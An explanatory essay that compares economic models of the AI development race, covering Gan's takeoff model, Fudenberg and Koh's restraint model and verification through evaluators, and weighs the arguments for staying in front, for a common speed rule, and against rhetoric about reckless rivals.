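Gan's working paper of November 2026 quantifies the difference between competing and slowing down together. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical developers each choose, once and permanently, what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

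Danger comes from running a powerful model and from each step to a stronger one. Safety research reduces both dangers, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. A slower developer spends longer at each stage but has done more safety research by the time it gets there.

A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys all three businesses. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer keeps its business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth as much as the three businesses combined. A one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5.

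Suppose one of the three developers considers taking a month longer. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, delaying the payoff by a month reduces the developer's expected gain by 0.25 percent. Falling behind in the race reduces it by another 2.5 percent. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 2.75 percent of its current value. Because the delay makes only one of the three systems safer, a developer would wait alone only if a month's delay by all three would raise that chance by at least about 8.25 percent of its current value.

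With N developers, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's final value, and a number κ for how much a month's lead matters, the improvement must be at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Under a common rule, all the developers wait together, so nobody falls behind and all the systems become safer. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it brings an improvement of just r, or 0.25 percent.

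Part of the gap between 8.25 and 0.25 percent comes from the contest for the prize. The rest comes from what Gan calls the hazard externality, meaning each developer ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. The table shows what happens when one or both of these causes disappear.

| | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
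| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The 37-month figure comes from applying Gan's formula. The risk under a common rule falls further, to 4.1 percent, if every developer also raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent. The comparable risk for racing developers that make the same increase is 53.6 percent.

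These figures are illustrative calibrations from one working paper, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing developers devote half their computing power to capability research, then chose κ to match the example. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it, to 3.8 percent, but the benefit is less than a third as large.

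The common rule is also close to a standstill. It works in the model because total computing power doubles every six months whatever the developers do. After 69 months, 0.06 percent of the total is more than three times as much computing power as 50 percent was at the start. Companies might not keep buying chips at that rate if their products hardly improved.

Gan also assumes that safety researchers learn as much from weak models as from strong ones. His formulas imply that developers under the common rule spend about 64 of the 69 months in the lower half of the capability scale. If Amodei is right that weak models reveal little about the dangers of strong ones, much of that time would be less useful than Gan assumes. If safety research taught nothing, slowing down would only prolong the exposure to danger.

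### One developer slows down

Gan also works out what happens when one developer restrains itself and the other two respond as they like. The last column below is calculated from Gan's payoff formula and isn't in the paper.

| Restrained developer's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one slows | Risk if all three do | Change in the restrained developer's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
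| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | −21% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | −3% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | −1% |

One developer's near-total stop achieves about 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. The two remaining rivals slow down only a little because their incentives conflict. With one fewer competitor, each is more likely to win the prize and so has more to lose in a catastrophe. But the race between them is also closer, so each month of speed matters more. With Gan's figures, the two effects cancel out for a small cutback, and if the prize were smaller, the rivals would speed up.

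Cutting research from 50 to 5 percent lowers the risk by 10 percentage points but reduces the developer's expected payoff by only about 3 percent, because its higher chance of survival nearly offsets its lower chance of winning. A developer that cared even slightly about people outside the company might accept that. It would lose even less from a pause as short as OpenAI's first one, since arriving two weeks late would reduce its chance of the prize from 33.3 to 32.5 percent.

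The White House accord has no effect on speed in this model, because each developer gains as much as before by going faster. Its audits might still reduce the risk by leading companies to do more safety research. If every developer spent 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the racing developers would raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent in response, but the risk would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. That is a larger reduction than one developer achieves by almost stopping. However, the accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research.

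### When restraint can last without a rule

In Gan's model, developers choose their speed once, so none of them can punish a rival that breaks a promise. Voluntary restraint has a better chance in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where two firms can change speed at any time.

In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than a racing firm's speed of 1. Disaster is possible only while the most capable system is ahead of safety research, and in the simplest version the risk is then a constant h per year. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability rises. If two equally capable firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) a year than if both kept pace with safety research. If h is smaller than that difference, no promise to hold back will last.

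A firm whose rival will never slow down can hold off the danger while it is ahead by staying at the safe pace, but it gives up (1 − g)α a year in growth. It will stay at that pace for a time only if h exceeds (1 − g)α.

With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.9 and g = 0.5, racing is the only stable outcome if the danger is below 5 percent a year. Between 5 and 50 percent, restraint can be stable too. A firm that is ahead would therefore slow down against a rival that was certain to keep racing only if it thought the danger was above 50 percent a year. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's own examples, slowing down against such a rival leaves the leader worse off, but only by about 1.5 percent. As in Gan's model, moderate restraint can be a mistake that does the company little harm.

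Secrecy weakens restraint because a firm that breaks an agreement unseen for a time L gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if its rival races from then on. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give the longest period of secrecy at which restraint can still last. With the values above and a discount rate of 20 percent a year, the results are as follows:

| Danger per year when capability is ahead of safety | Longest secrecy that restraint survives |
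|---|---|
| 6% | 2 months |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 20% | 23 months |

The less dangerous the firms think racing is, the sooner each must be able to see what the other is doing. Amodei's evaluators are therefore useful even though they don't limit anyone's speed. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that the evaluators could shorten or remove the period of secrecy.

That works only if competitors trust the evaluators. The American Conservative points out that METR, the organisation Amodei names as an example, has received money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic has since hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. Neither fact shows that the evaluations are biased, but a suspicious rival could use either as a reason to keep racing.

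### The case for staying in front

Anthropic argues that it should continue because a careful developer that stops while others go on loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. Amodei adds that refusing to build powerful AI might leave it to authoritarian governments. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei wants democracies to slow down without losing their lead over China.

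Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this view some support. In it, the most capable system determines the danger, so the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up, but a developer in second place can't. Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead fits this reasoning. The modified version of Armstrong and colleagues' race also supports the view, because when a careful team refused to give up any safety, its reckless rival won and disaster was certain.

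In Gan's model, by contrast, the risk would fall from 75 to 53 percent if one of the three developers left the race. The remaining two would each have fewer rivals to beat, so they would cut their capability research to 11 percent. But Gan's developers are all equally careful, so the model can't be used to test the argument for staying in front, which depends on one developer being much safer than the rest.

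Staying ahead also helps only if the leader eventually uses its lead to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public, and asks why the industry should regulate itself. Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and a company that always sees a rival close behind will never have to delay. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which abilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long. Unless a careful developer answers those questions in advance, outsiders can't distinguish its strategy from ordinary racing.

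### The case for a common rule

A rule that binds every developer lets a careful one slow down without falling behind. It also restrains reckless competitors that no argument would persuade. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays AI by only 12 months lowers the risk from 75 to 47 percent, a larger reduction than one developer achieves by almost stopping.

The American Conservative objects that such rules would create a cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to comply. This drawback is real, but a limit that applied only to the few companies with the most computing power would reduce it. That limit would have to tighten quickly when a new company caught up.

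The New Indian Express notes that Amodei's model for a "speed limit" is the set of agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles, which satellites could count. Limits on AI development are harder to verify because a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Gan's rule would be especially hard to verify, since inspectors would have to distinguish capability research from everything else a company does with its chips.

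A domestic rule may also make competition with other countries more dangerous. Gan's companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), finds that some domestic rules concentrate the delay late in the takeoff period, when systems are very capable and a foreign competitor can catch up. Rules that spread the delay more evenly carry less of this danger. The paper discusses a proposal in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, declare their computing power, and let inspectors count chips and audit data centres. The pause would reassure each country only if that country could detect cheating by the other and respond in time.

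### The case against talking about reckless rivals

Warnings about reckless rivals can help make those rivals reckless. Baliga and Sjöström showed that a small suspicion that the other side is reckless can push two reluctant sides into an arms race. Anthropic's policy is a real example of a milder effect, since the company withdrew a promise to pause because it expected careless competitors, though it had not yet met any.

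Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express compares such statements with a race model from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a larger prize for the winner leaves less room for agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials who can't accept falling behind might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. The language of rivalry also affects how others hear a proposal to slow down. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, dismissed Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

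AI developers would still race if they stopped talking about reckless rivals. The developers in Gan's model have identical aims, know everything about each other and have no suspicions, yet they race because a head start is valuable. If that is also the main reason companies race, changing what they gain by building advanced AI first will do more to slow the race than changing what they say.

What developers warn about may still matter. Within two days, several competitors publicly agreed with the part of Amodei's essay about the dangers of the industry's own systems. According to The New Indian Express, the essay has three paragraphs on restricting China's supply of chips and one sentence on sharing accident information with Beijing. In the KU Leuven model, greater fear of a catastrophe makes the country that is behind stop sprinting, but having fewer chips does not.
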